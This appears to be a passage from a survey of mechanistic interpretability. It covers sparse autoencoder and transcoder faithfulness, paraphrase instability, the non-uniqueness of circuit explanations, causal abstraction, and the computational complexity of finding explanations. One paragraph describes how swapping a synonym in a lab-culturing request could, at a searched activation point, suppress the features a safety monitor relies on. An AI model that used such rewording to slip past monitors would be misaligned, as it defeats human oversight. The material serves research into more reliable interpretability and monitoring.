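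Claflin (2026) trained an autoencoder with 50,000 features on the middle layer of OpenLLaMA-3B, an open language model, in *Feature Integration Spaces*. The autoencoder could use 1,024 features for each word and accounted for 86.4% of the variance in the activations. The counting argument can't explain the remaining 13.6%, because the minimum error it implies with this many features active in a layer of 3,200 dimensions is less than 1%, even for random activations.

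The missing part affected the model's predictions more than its size suggests. Claflin replaced the model's activations with the autoencoder's copies and measured how much its next-word predictions changed, using the *KL divergence*, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The change was about three times as large as the one from random errors of the same size. Wes Gurnee had earlier found ratios between 2 and 4.5.

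Claflin removed some of this error by adding a component that corrects the reconstruction using combinations of the active features, and training it together with the autoencoder. The reconstruction error fell by 41.3% and the error in the predictions by 51.6%. This makes the explanation more complicated, because a reader has to consider how features combine as well as which ones are active. The experiment covers one layer of one small model, so these figures don't show how well the best autoencoders for the largest models perform.

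Larger dictionaries help with reconstruction but can make the features worse. Shi and colleagues describe a comparison of more than 200 dictionaries for two language models. Going from about 4,000 to 65,000 features improved reconstruction for all seven designs. For six of the seven, it also worsened *absorption*, where a specific feature takes over part of a general one. For example, a feature for words that begin with S might stay inactive for "snake" because another feature already covers that word. They also describe a fitted curve on which the error levels off as dictionaries grow. This is evidence about the training methods and sizes used to fit the curve, and it doesn't establish a minimum error for every method.

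The clearest evidence comes from artificial data, where researchers know the true features. Korznikov and colleagues, whose work Shi and colleagues summarise, generated activations from 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and trained autoencoders with 3,200 features. Two common designs accounted for about 67% of the variance but found only 3 of the 3,200 directions. When all features were equally common, a third design, which keeps the k largest values for each input, found 99.9% of them. The data and the number of features were the same, so the other two designs failed because of how they worked.

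When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, the same two designs accounted for 71% of the variance but found only 7% to 9% of the directions, nearly all of them among the most common. No design found more than 43% of the directions. A better method might improve on these results too, but nobody has shown by how much.

Results are similar for models trained on records of chess games, where researchers can check features against the known position of every piece. Karvonen and colleagues found that the best autoencoders recovered the board with a score of 0.85 out of 1, while linear probes scored 0.98. The autoencoders therefore missed some information that was in the activations, though the probes had an advantage because researchers trained a separate one to detect each property of the board.

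### The right outputs from the wrong mechanism

A small reconstruction error is less reassuring for a transcoder than for an autoencoder, because a transcoder is supposed to copy a computation. Chris Olah of Anthropic built a toy example of how this can go wrong, which he describes as very preliminary. In Olah (2025), *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, the original network computes the absolute value of each input separately:

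y_i = ReLU(x_i) + ReLU(−x_i)

The inputs are mostly zeros, with occasional random values between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on such data learns almost exactly these two units for each input. Olah then mixed in one repeated input p, with ones in its first three places and zeros everywhere else. With p making up 5% of the training data, the transcoder learned an extra feature:

p · ReLU(λ p·x − b)

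Here λ and b are numbers that the transcoder learns, and p·x is the sum of the first three inputs. This feature becomes active for p and outputs p, which is the correct answer. The transcoder has memorised p, but the original network processes p like any other input and has no part that detects it.

The sparsity penalty causes this because the transcoder needs three active features for p without the extra feature and only one with it. Olah found that memorisation depended on how often p appeared multiplied by how strongly training favoured sparsity. The extra feature therefore made the explanation shorter but its mechanism wrong, although the outputs on the training data were right. The right and wrong mechanisms may give different answers on unusual inputs.

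The difference shows up in the *Jacobian*, the table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. In the original network, each output depends only on its own input, so all off-diagonal entries are zero. The extra feature makes each of the first three outputs depend on all three inputs. Olah added a penalty for differences between the two Jacobians, which removed the memorised feature almost completely but left some of the other features slightly rotated. He doubts that a perfect match is desirable for real models, because superposition probably adds small entries to the Jacobian that don't correspond to any mechanism worth explaining.

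This mismatch is not a fundamental limit, because a simple, correct transcoder exists and training finds it when no input is repeated. But researchers studying a real model don't have the correct transcoder to compare with, and they would need to check more than the outputs to notice the problem.

### Features under paraphrase

Small changes in wording can also change which features are active. In September 2026, Ladner and Althoff tested this on five language models. They chose a word in each sentence and rewrote the text before it in three ways. A minor paraphrase replaced one word with a synonym, and a medium one replaced every content word. For a major paraphrase, another language model rephrased the sentence. They then compared the 20 most active features at the chosen word before and after each rewrite, measuring overlap as the number of features in both lists divided by the number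 in either list. If 15 of the 20 features are in both lists, the overlap is 15/25 = 0.6.

The table gives the lowest overlaps that their search found, averaged over layers.

| Model | Replacement | Minor | Medium | Major |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Autoencoder | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| GPT-2 | Transcoder | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Autoencoder | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Transcoder | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
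| Gemma 3 1B | Autoencoder | 0.69 | 0.49 | 0.44 |
| Gemma 3 1B | Transcoder | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Autoencoder | 0.66 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Transcoder | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | Autoencoder | 0.49 | 0.29 | 0.20 |

In the worst layer of GPT-2, the overlap for the autoencoder fell to 0.27 for minor paraphrases and 0.05 for major ones.

These figures are based on the lowest overlap found for each sentence, not on an average over its real paraphrases. Ladner and Althoff recorded the activations from each sentence's paraphrases, drew a box around them that allows every coordinate to vary separately, and searched the box for the point with the least overlap. A better search might find an even lower overlap. But the box also contains combinations of values that no sentence produces, a problem that also affects activation patching.

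Ladner and Althoff's most striking example is a sentence asking how someone could culture a sample with laboratory equipment bought online. The only change they allow is replacing "someone" with "somebody" or a similar synonym. At one point in the resulting box, four biological features dropped out of the eight most active features of Gemma 2 2B, so a safety monitor that relied on them would miss the request. But they found that point by searching for a way to suppress exactly those four features, and they don't show that any actual rewording reaches it.

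Their main contribution is a proven upper bound on the *faithfulness gap*, which is the largest difference in any coordinate, at any point in the box, between what the model and its replacement compute. They calculated the bound by adapting *formal verification*, a set of methods for proving that a program stays within given limits. For the autoencoder at layer 1 of GPT-2, they certified a gap below 1. The bound grew in later layers. Their searches also found larger actual errors there, so cautious calculations alone don't explain the growth.

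They then retrained the autoencoder at layer 6 with a loss that includes the possible errors across the whole box. The certified bound fell by about 90%, and the average number of active features fell from 74.4 to 13.9. Sparsity and this kind of faithfulness improved together, so the original autoencoder was far from a fundamental trade-off between them.

The new guarantee is still weak. In one set of runs, the median bound after retraining was about 50, even though the median box extended only about 0.7 from its centre. Retraining also slightly worsened the reconstruction of the original sentences. In a separate test with boxes that extended only 0.01, autoencoders trained in the same way had a median bound of 30.4, compared with 11.0 for the original autoencoder.

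Even after retraining, Ladner and Althoff could prove that only two or three of the top 20 features would survive everywhere in the box. They suggest that the model is partly responsible, since its next-word prediction changed in 21% of the minor paraphrases. If a model reacts differently to a synonym, a faithful explanation should change as well. So low overlap alone doesn't show that an autoencoder is unfaithful. The faithfulness gap is better evidence, because it compares the autoencoder with the model at the same point.

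Each certificate also covers only one layer. Verifying a whole model would require the possible outputs of each block to fit inside the box that the researchers checked for the next block. At layer 6 of GPT-2, the box is about five times too small.

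## When several mechanisms explain one network

Two researchers can disagree about how a single network with fixed weights works. One says that certain neurons carry out a task in three steps, the other identifies different neurons and different steps, and both explanations pass every test the researchers agreed on beforehand.

Statisticians call a model *identifiable* if enough data would leave only one possible value for each of its parameters. Similarly, an explanation of a network is identifiable if the evidence and the chosen criteria rule out every other explanation.

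### Different weights, same function

Some failures of identifiability are harmless. If two neurons in the same layer trade places and take all their connections with them, the list of weights changes but the function doesn't. A layer of 10 neurons has 3,628,800 such orderings. Rescaling has a similar effect in networks that use ReLU, because doubling the input of a ReLU doubles its output. For every x,

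3 · ReLU(2x + 1) = 1.5 · ReLU(4x + 2)

Someone who sees only a network's outputs can't tell which of these sets of weights it has. This hardly matters for interpretability, because an explanation of one version also fits the other after renumbering and rescaling the neurons.

It is less clear what happens when the weights are fixed and known. Consider a network built by hand to compute XOR ("exclusive or"), which is 1 when exactly one of the inputs A and B is 1:

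h₁ = ReLU(A + B)

h₂ = ReLU(A + B − 1)

output = h₁ − 2h₂

| A | B | h₁ | h₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The first neuron, h₁, is active when A or B is 1, and the second, h₂, when both are. The last step could be "h₁ is active and h₂ is not" or "exactly one of h₁ and h₂ is active". These rules disagree only when h₂ is active and h₁ is not, which never happens for these four inputs. A researcher could force that combination by patching, and the output would be −2, which is closer to 0 than to 1 and so favours the first rule. But the network would then be in a state it never reaches by itself.

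### Counting the explanations of a tiny network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) wanted to find out how many explanations of a network pass the usual tests. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, they trained networks small enough for a computer to list the candidates. They count two explanations as incompatible if both try to explain the same behaviour by the same method but propose different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network.

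The experiments used two strategies that researchers also use on larger models. The first starts with the circuit. A program tries every part of the network by itself, keeps those that still compute XOR perfectly, and then looks for logic gates that match each neuron's activations. The second starts with an algorithm, in this case a logical formula. A program searches for neurons that could hold the formula's intermediate results and tests them by patching.

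In one XOR network with two hidden layers of three neurons, 85 different circuits computed XOR perfectly. These circuits had an average of 535.8 logical interpretations each, or 45,543 in all. Only two formulas were tested on this network using the second strategy, and both fitted, in a total of 159 ways.

A second XOR network shows how one circuit can have many readings. One of its circuits has 24. In half of them, the first neuron computes "not both" and the second computes "neither", and in the other half the roles are reversed. Either neuron can have either role because each has three activation levels, depending on how many inputs are 1, and a reader can put the cutoff between "off" and "on" above or below the middle level. Many of the remaining differences between readings are like the one in the hand-built network, where two gates give different outputs only for a combination that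 never occurs.

Méloux and colleagues then varied the networks and their training, using several logic gates besides XOR.

| Change | Explanations found from circuits | Explanations found from algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons per hidden layer, 2 → 5 | Median 38 → 910,000 | Median 8 → 3,700 |
| Noise added to the training inputs | Average 107,000 → 285,000 | Average 9.86 → 9.89 (no significant change) |
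| More gates learned at once | Fewer, up to 4 gates | Fewer, up to 4 gates |
| Training to a much lower error | No significant change below a loss of 0.1 | Slightly fewer algorithms |

Fewer than 2% of the networks of different sizes had exactly one minimal match with an algorithm, and none had exactly one interpretation of a circuit. The 2% figure excludes networks where the search found no explanation. The search skipped the largest circuits, so the true counts for circuits are higher.

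The second strategy left far fewer explanations, probably in part because it requires interventions to have the right effect. It also considered fewer kinds of gates, so the two counts aren't directly comparable. Some of the remaining explanations are also very similar. In the second XOR network, four of 56 formulas passed. One is "(A or B) and not (A and B)". Another is the same formula with both intermediate results negated, so that a neuron's "on" becomes "off". The other two are related in the same way, but each includes a redundant check. A more substantial ambiguity is where the network computes "A or B", since it could be in either of two neurons.

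Méloux and colleagues found that preferring simpler explanations did not single one out. They also doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to reject a completely different explanation. Kolmogorov complexity can't break such ties, because changing the programming language can change its value by up to a constant, and for explanations only a few gates long, that constant can be larger than the differences in complexity between them.

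They also tried a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. They could list circuits only in its final layers, which they had given just three neurons each to make a search possible, but they found 3,209 valid ones there. If the earlier layers contain any valid circuit, the whole network has at least 3,209. This shows that a larger network can have the same problem, but nobody can list the circuits of a language model in this way.

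### Matching interventions

The patching test in the second strategy comes from a theory called *causal abstraction*. In this theory, an algorithm explains a network if changing a variable in the algorithm has the same effect as changing the corresponding part of the network.

Suppose a network adds three digits, a, b and c, and someone proposes that it first computes a + b and then adds c. To test this, a researcher runs the network on 1, 2 and 4, where a + b is 3, and on 5, 3 and 6, where a + b is 8. The researcher then copies the part of the activations that supposedly holds a + b from the second run into the first. If the proposal is right, the first run's output should change from 7 to 8 + 4 = 12. The share of such tests that the network passes is its *interchange intervention accuracy*.

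The variable may not correspond to any single neuron, so the researcher also needs an *alignment map*, a reversible function φ that rewrites the activations h in new coordinates. She computes φ(h), replaces the values of the coordinates that represent a + b, and uses the inverse of φ to convert the result back into activations. Distributed alignment search uses a linear map, which can rotate the coordinates but not bend them. The definition of causal abstraction allows any reversible map.

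Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under five assumptions, this much freedom lets nearly any network be matched to any algorithm for the same task.

1. The possible inputs can be numbered one by one, as texts can.
2. No two inputs produce identical activations in any layer.
3. In every layer, each possible output has some activations that lead to it.
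4. The network has room to give each variable of the algorithm its own neuron, in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in every layer.
5. The network and the algorithm give the same answer to every input.

Under these assumptions, a perfect alignment map exists for every swap that uses values from real inputs. Sutter and colleagues argue that the assumptions are reasonable for modern networks. They prove that, ignoring rounding, the second holds with probability 1 for randomly initialised transformers. The third can fail in theory for language models with large vocabularies.

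The adding network shows how the trick works. Suppose one of its layers only stores the three digits, as 124, and a later layer adds them up. An unrestricted map can decode the digits, compute 1 + 2 = 3 itself, and put the 3 in one coordinate and the original 124 in another. After the researcher replaces the 3 with 8, the inverse map receives 8 and 124. It can work out that the answer should be 8 + 4 = 12, and return activations that lead to that answer, such as 840. The test succeeds, although this layer never added anything. The same trick would support the claim that the layer computes b + c. (A reversible map needs different activations for every case, but real numbers leave plenty of room between 840 and 841.)

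The theorem therefore exposes a weakness in one test of explanations, but it doesn't rule out a definite mechanism in the network. In the example, anyone who inspects the map can see that the map does the addition.

### Networks that have learned nothing

The theorem guarantees only that a suitable map exists, and finding it might be impossible in practice. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained increasingly powerful maps. In their first task, a small network receives four short lists of numbers and should answer "true" if the first two lists match and the last two also match, or if neither pair matches. With linear maps, the algorithm that checks the two pairs separately fitted the early layers well and the third layer much worse. That would suggest the network checks the pairs early and then combines the results. With non-linear maps, the algorithm fitted every layer almost perfectly,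 so the fit no longer indicated where the network checks the pairs. Even for networks with random weights, the most powerful maps passed more than 80% of the tests.

Another algorithm, which copies the first list and does everything else in one step, passed only about half of the tests, whichever map was used. When Sutter and colleagues cut the training data from 1.28 million examples to 1,000, a non-linear map reached over 99% on those 1,000 examples. A map of this size could apparently memorise a small set of cases but was not powerful enough for the full task.

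They also tested Pythia, a family of open language models, on completing a sentence with the right one of two names. The proposed algorithm uses an intermediate variable to record the order in which the names appear. Of the four model sizes tested, only the two larger ones, with 160 and 410 million parameters, had learned the task. But non-linear maps matched the algorithm perfectly to randomly initialised models of all four sizes. Those models had no training, so in effect the map had learned the task. They also don't satisfy the theorem's fifth assumption, so the experiment covers cases that the theorem doesn't.

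Testing the maps on new names changed this result. In the first experiment, the training and test sentences were different but could share names. When Sutter and colleagues used separate sets of names, even a complex map no longer worked for the untrained 410-million-parameter model. For the trained model, the non-linear map still worked perfectly and a linear map worked reasonably well. Testing a map on new cases can therefore distinguish at least some real mechanisms from ones that come from the map itself.

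Such a test isn't always possible. XOR has only four inputs, so a researcher who needs all of them to fit an explanation has none left to test it on. A sufficiently powerful map might also learn a general rule instead of memorising names, and would then succeed on new names too.

The other remedy is to allow only linear maps. As the largest Pythia model trained, the linear map's success rose roughly in step with the model's performance, while the most powerful non-linear map was nearly perfect from the start. Sutter and colleagues say this makes linear maps intuitively more believable, but that they can't justify the intuition formally. Linear maps also sometimes did better than the model, so they too may learn part of the task. Models may also represent some information non-linearly. Other researchers have found that language models represent the days of the week on a circle and numbers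 on a helix. A strict rule against non-linear maps could miss such structure, while a looser rule needs a limit on how non-linear a map can be, and nobody has a principled way to set one.

### Dictionaries that differ from run to run

Linear methods can also give conflicting results. For example, the dictionary of a sparse autoencoder depends on the *seed*, which sets the random numbers that training starts from. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders with about 131,000 features on one part of Llama 3 8B, an open language model. With the same model and data, only 30% of the features were shared across seeds. They saw the same effect in three language models and with several autoencoder designs. Autoencoders that keep only the k largest values depended more on the seed than those with a sparsity penalty, even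 at the same level of sparsity.

They conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the activations, not a complete list of the features the model really uses. The result rules out treating the dictionary from a single run as that list. It is weaker evidence about the model itself, because different runs may stop at different imperfect solutions. The autoencoders trained on artificial data also missed most of the true directions, even though those directions were definite.

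The features an autoencoder finds also depend on the size of its dictionary. Small dictionaries are incomplete, and the entries of large ones are often not basic. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask (2025) moved features from a larger autoencoder into a smaller one. Some of them improved the smaller autoencoder by adding information it had been missing, while others could replace features it already had. Leask then trained a further autoencoder on the feature directions of another autoencoder, and found that features from a large dictionary often split into combinations of features from a smaller one. For instance, a large dictionary might have one feature for red cars where a smaller one has separate features for "red" and "car". Leask recommends looking for basic units in some other way, or choosing the dictionary size that suits the task.

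More recent work suggests that the disagreement between seeds matters less than the 30% figure implies. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, estimated how likely each feature was to reappear in an independently trained autoencoder. Features that usually reappeared carried most of the information needed to reconstruct the activations and predict the next word. Unstable features had little effect individually, and most responded to rare surface details of the text rather than its meaning.

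Gerasimov and colleagues also built an artificial example in which different runs find the same small subspace but divide it into different features. To see how this can happen, suppose the activations for some property are spread evenly around a circle. One autoencoder might cover the circle's plane with three features pointing at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and another with three at 60, 180 and 300 degrees. Either set can produce any point in the plane by adding positive amounts of at most two features, so the two sets are equally accurate and equally sparse. But every feature in one set is at least 60 degrees from every feature in the other. Comparing the runs feature by feature would show no matches, even though both found the same plane.

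This suggests describing the plane rather than the three directions. However, a stable feature isn't necessarily trustworthy. A transcoder that memorises a repeated input, as in Olah's toy example, would presumably do so from most seeds, because the sparsity penalty favours memorisation. Rare features may also matter to someone looking for rare failures, even if their average effect is small.

### When two explanations count as one

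Some rival explanations differ only in how they divide up or label the same thing, so a rule for when to count them as one would help. Sun and Toneva (2026) propose in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* that two interpretations are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. By this standard, the two XOR formulas that differ only in negated labels should count as one explanation.

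Nobody can list every network that implements an interpretation, so they use an approximation. Starting from two models, they make variants of each by changing components that don't affect the behaviour in question. They then check whether a model's activations are closer to those of its own variant or to those of the other model. "Closer" here means easier to convert into each other by a linear transformation. If the two models work in the same way, the variant should be closer about half the time. If they work differently, it should be closer nearly every time. With n rounds of two comparisons each, and s comparisons in which the variant is closer, their score is

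1 − |s/n − 1|

This is 1 if the variant is closer in half of the comparisons, and 0 if it always is.

To check the score, Sun and Toneva wrote six algorithms that decide whether a list contains each of the numbers from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list first, and the other two count. They turned each algorithm into 100 different transformers, so they knew in advance which models worked alike. Scores were high for models with the same algorithm, but averaged 0.43 among the four sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting.

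They then applied it to the name-completion task in GPT-2 and Pythia models. Earlier researchers had found that each family uses its own circuit, which is much the same across model sizes. The scores averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. A researcher might therefore explain a small model and apply the explanation to a larger one in the same family. But two of the Pythia models were unexpectedly similar to GPT-2 models, and the reason is unclear.

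Intermediate scores are harder to interpret. GPT-2's ordinary next-word prediction scored 0.48 when compared with its identification of parts of speech, slightly above the average among the sorting algorithms. The method also compares activations using linear transformations, so the question of whether the relevant information is linear applies here too. A high score shows only that two models share an interpretation, not what that interpretation is or which of several candidates to prefer.

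### Circuits that survive a change of examples

Researchers usually find a circuit by running a model on a set of examples, and changing a few examples can change the circuit. *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) reduces this instability by voting. The method deletes examples at random, runs a circuit-finding program on the rest, and repeats this many times. A component belongs to the final circuit if more than a share τ of the runs include it, and stays out if more than τ exclude it. Otherwise the method leaves it undecided.

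If p is the probability of deleting each example, the guarantee covers up to r insertions, deletions or substitutions, where r is

log(1.5 − τ) / log p, rounded down

With r changes to the examples, the random deletion removes every changed example with probability at least p^r, and the run is then the same as before. The changes can therefore lower a component's share of the votes by at most 1 − p^r. With τ = 0.95 and p = 0.9, five changes lower it by at most 0.41, which leaves at least 0.54, still a majority, but six could take it below one half. With p = 0.5, the formula doesn't guarantee a majority after even one change, so a strong guarantee requires discarding most of the examples in every run.

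Anani and colleagues state a slightly stronger theorem, in which the decision itself stays the same. But a component that falls from 95% of the votes to 54% would become undecided under their own rule. The calculation guarantees that the majority stays on the same side. (As the method estimates the votes from a limited number of runs, even this holds only with a chosen level of confidence.)

In tests on image classifiers and GPT-2, the certified circuits had up to 80% fewer components and up to 56% higher accuracy than ordinary ones. For African crocodiles, the method kept a neuron that responds to teeth and left out one that responds to birds. These results are good evidence that some disagreements between circuits come from accidental features of the examples.

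A stable explanation may still not be unique. Two programs could each be perfectly stable, returning the same circuit every time, yet return different circuits from among the 85 perfect XOR circuits.

### Is this complementarity?

Niels Bohr called two descriptions in quantum mechanics *complementary* when a full account needs both but no single experiment can apply both. For example, an apparatus that measures an electron's position precisely cannot also measure its momentum precisely. Rival explanations of a network can seem complementary in this sense.

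But a researcher can use these explanations together. She can check all 85 XOR circuits on the same network and the same four inputs, in any order, without one check affecting another. Some of the explanations are the same claim in different words. Others imply different results for some intervention, which she can test on a copy of the network. If two neurons both seem to compute "A or B", the network may compute it in both places, and the explanations conflict only if each is meant to identify the only place where this happens.

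Méloux and colleagues suggest comparing rival explanations of a network to the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian forms of classical mechanics. The Lagrangian form describes a pendulum by its position and velocity, and the Hamiltonian form by its position and momentum. The two make identical predictions, but Méloux and colleagues regard them as incompatible accounts of what exists. However, a standard formula converts one description of the pendulum into the other, so a physicist can use whichever makes the problem easier. Most rival explanations of networks look more like these two descriptions than like position and momentum in the uncertainty principle.

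Some philosophers of science accept several explanations of one thing when they have different purposes, but Méloux and colleagues deliberately compared explanations of the XOR networks that had the same purpose. They also consider the pragmatic reply that an explanation needn't be the only one as long as it is useful, for example for predicting or controlling the network. In the dispute over dormant pathways, Wu and colleagues defended their method partly by arguing that its explanations still allowed them to predict and control the model. An engineer who wants to turn off a behaviour may need only one set of components that does so reliably, but an auditor who wants to know whether the behaviour could return by another route needs to know about the other sets as well.

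## How hard is it to compute an explanation?

Each extra component in a network doubles the number of sets an auditor has to check to find every set of components that could produce a behaviour. A short and faithful explanation might therefore exist but take too long to find. Complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how much work problems take, can sometimes show that no future method will avoid this delay. Researchers have applied it to questions about neural networks since 2020.

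### Undecidable questions and slow ones

In 1953 Henry Rice published a theorem about properties of what a program computes, such as "it outputs zero for every input". The theorem shows that if some programs have such a property and others don't, no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether that program has it. This is because programs can run forever, and no algorithm can always tell in advance which ones will.

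Rice's theorem doesn't apply to a single pass through an ordinary neural network, which always ends after a fixed number of steps. If the network has finitely many possible inputs, anyone can in principle run it on all of them and settle any question about its outputs. The bank's form with ten yes-or-no questions has 1,024 possible inputs, so this takes a computer a moment. A form with 100 questions has about 10^30, and checking a billion of them a second would take about 40 trillion years. Such a question is decidable but may be *intractable*, which means that every method of answering it takes an impractical amount of time. (A language model with an unlimited external memory could carry out any program, and Rice's theorem would then apply to the combination. Real memories are finite.)

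A cleverer method might be much faster than trying every input. Computer scientists call a problem easy, and put it in the class *P*, if some algorithm solves it in *polynomial time*, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size n, such as n² or n³.

The class *NP* contains the yes-or-no problems where a short piece of evidence lets someone confirm a "yes" in polynomial time. "Can this applicant get the loan by changing at most three answers?" is in NP, because anyone given a suitable set of changes can confirm that they work by running the network on the changed form. A problem is *NP-hard* if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would provide one for every problem in NP, and *NP-complete* if it is also in NP. Nearly all computer scientists believe that no NP-hard problem has a polynomial-time algorithm. This conjecture, written P ≠ NP, is unproven,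 and the hardness results below depend on it or on similar conjectures.

Questions about networks also involve three other classes:

- *coNP* contains problems where a short piece of evidence confirms a "no". "Do these four answers guarantee a rejection, whatever else is on the form?" is an example, because a single approved form with the same four answers refutes it.
- *Σ₂ᵖ* contains problems that ask for a choice that holds up against every response, such as "Are there any four answers that guarantee a rejection?" Computer scientists believe that its hardest problems are harder than anything in NP, since even confirming a proposed set of four answers means ruling out every counterexample.
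- *#P* contains counting problems, such as how many of the possible forms the bank would approve.

### Explaining a single decision

*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) compares three kinds of model with yes-or-no inputs. A linear model adds up weighted inputs and compares the total with a threshold. A decision diagram is a flowchart that checks one input at a time, never the same one twice on the way to an answer. Decision trees are a special case. The third kind is a multilayer network with ReLU activations.

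| Question | Linear model | Decision diagram | Multilayer network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can changing at most k inputs change the answer? | P | P | NP-complete |
| Do these input values guarantee the answer? | P | P | coNP-complete |
| Do any k of the input values guarantee the answer? | P | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| With some values fixed, how many inputs get a "yes"? | #P-complete | P | #P-complete |

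Explanations are mostly easy to compute for linear models. Suppose a bank gives 5 points for a good income, 3 for a steady job and 1 for savings, and approves anyone with at least 4. An applicant with all three has 9 points. Without the income she would still have 4, but without the income and the job she would have 1, so the smallest change that gets her rejected is two answers. Her income alone guarantees approval. Barceló and colleagues call a set of input values that guarantees the output a *sufficient reason*. A computer can find both kinds of explanation by ranking the answers and starting with the most important, because each answer is worth a fixed number of points. In a multilayer network, the effect of one answer can depend on all the others, so the computer can't rely on such a ranking.

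Finding the smallest sufficient reason for a decision tree's output is NP-complete, even though decision trees are considered easy to read. So whether a model counts as interpretable depends on the question you ask about it. Barceló and colleagues say their complexity-based measure is not the definitive notion of interpretability.

The hardness proofs use *reduction*, which turns a problem already known to be hard into a question about a network. The proof for the smallest change starts from *vertex cover*, an NP-complete problem about graphs. The graph can be pictured as a museum whose rooms are joined by corridors. A guard standing in a room can see every corridor that leads out of it, and the problem is to decide whether k guards can watch all the corridors.

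Take four rooms in a row, A, B, C and D, with a corridor between each pair of neighbours. In a simplified version of their construction, each input is 1 if the room has a guard and 0 if it doesn't, and the network has one neuron for each corridor:

h₁ = ReLU(1 − A − B)

h₂ = ReLU(1 − B − C)

h₃ = ReLU(1 − C − D)

Each of the three neurons is 1 when nobody is watching its corridor, and the output is "yes" if they add up to zero and "no" otherwise. With no guards, all three are 1 and the answer is "no". Changing only B to 1 leaves the corridor between C and D unwatched, so the answer is still "no", but changing both B and C gives "yes". The smallest change that flips the answer is two inputs, which is also the smallest number of guards that can watch every corridor. Any museum can be turned into a network this way, so a fast method for finding the smallest change in every network would also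 solve vertex cover quickly for every museum.

Each neuron in this network has a clear meaning, and "yes if the guards can see every corridor" describes the network exactly. Someone could understand the network completely and still be unable to work out the smallest change for a museum with 500 rooms. These theorems are about the difficulty of answering particular questions about a network, and a question can be hard to answer even when the network's mechanism is plain.

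A hard problem can also become manageable when one of its numbers is small. Suppose we have at most k guards to place. Any unwatched corridor needs a guard at one of its two ends, so we can try both, and repeat until the guards run out. There are at most 2^k combinations to try, so ten guards and 10,000 corridors take around ten million steps. Problems like this are *fixed-parameter tractable*, meaning that the fast-growing part of the running time depends only on the small number. Many other problems, such as finding k people in a large crowd who all know each other, appear not to be. Using a finer version of this classification, Barceló and colleagues show that the smallest change is harder to find in networks with 36 layers than in networks with 6, if the weights have limited precision and a further conjecture holds.

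### Searching for circuits

In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) asked similar questions about neurons instead of inputs. They distinguished circuits that must match the network on known inputs from circuits that must match it on every possible input.

| Task | Known inputs | Every possible input |
|---|---|---|
| Find a circuit of at most k neurons that gives the network's answer by itself | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
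| Find at most k neurons whose removal changes the answer | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Find at most k neurons to patch so that the answer becomes that of another input | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Check that the answer survives the removal of any k neurons from a given group | coNP-complete | coNP-hard |
| Count the circuits that give the network's answer | #P-complete | #P-hard |
| Find neurons that respond to one set of inputs and not to another | P | Open |
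| Find a working circuit and one neuron that it can't do without | P | Open |

Finding a small circuit is hard even when the network has few layers, few inputs and outputs, and small weights, so the number of layers is not the main source of difficulty. Checking every set of 5 neurons would mean checking about 8 trillion sets in a network of 1,000 neurons, and more than 10^27 in a network of a million. Assuming a standard conjecture, no algorithm can avoid this kind of growth for small circuits in general. Adolfi and colleagues also strengthened an earlier result by showing that small sufficient reasons are hard to find even in networks with a single hidden layer.

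Accepting an approximate answer doesn't help much either. Adolfi and colleagues rule out efficient algorithms that always find a circuit with at most a fixed number of neurons more than the smallest one, and efficient algorithms that can get as close to the smallest size as the user likes. They also rule out three kinds of algorithm that may occasionally fail or run slowly. The result about getting arbitrarily close doesn't by itself exclude a method whose circuits are never more than, say, twice the smallest size, which would be good enough for many purposes.

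The last task in the table is much easier because its requirement is weaker. If 1,000 neurons are removed one at a time, in any order, the network gives its usual answer at first and presumably doesn't once all of them are gone, so at some point removing one more neuron makes the difference. A computer can find such a point in about ten tests by repeatedly testing the midpoint and keeping a half that must contain one. If the network works without the first 640 neurons but fails without the first 641, the remaining 360 are a working circuit that needs neuron 641. Adolfi and colleagues call this circuit *quasi-minimal*. It may still contain hundreds of unnecessary neurons.

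They think this explains the mixed results of existing methods. A well-known program by Arthur Conmy and colleagues goes through a network's components one at a time and removes those that have little effect on the behaviour. It runs in polynomial time, so it is unlikely to find the smallest circuits in general, but it is well suited to finding quasi-minimal ones. This would explain why its circuits often include superfluous parts and can fail on untested inputs.

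Some of the harder tasks are also feasible on a small scale. Suppose an auditor suspects that ten neurons back each other up. To find out whether removing any combination of them changes the network's answer to a given input, she needs at most 1,024 tests, however large the network is.

### One input, every input, and other kinds of model

For circuits, matching the network on every possible input is harder than matching it on known ones. With explanations in terms of inputs, explaining every decision can be easier than explaining a single one. Shahaf Bassan, Guy Amir and Guy Katz compared the two in 2024. The smallest set of answers that settles the bank's decision for every applicant consists of exactly those answers that ever make a difference, so a computer can check each answer separately, though each check may be slow. For a single applicant, several different combinations of answers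 might each be enough, and the computer has to compare them.

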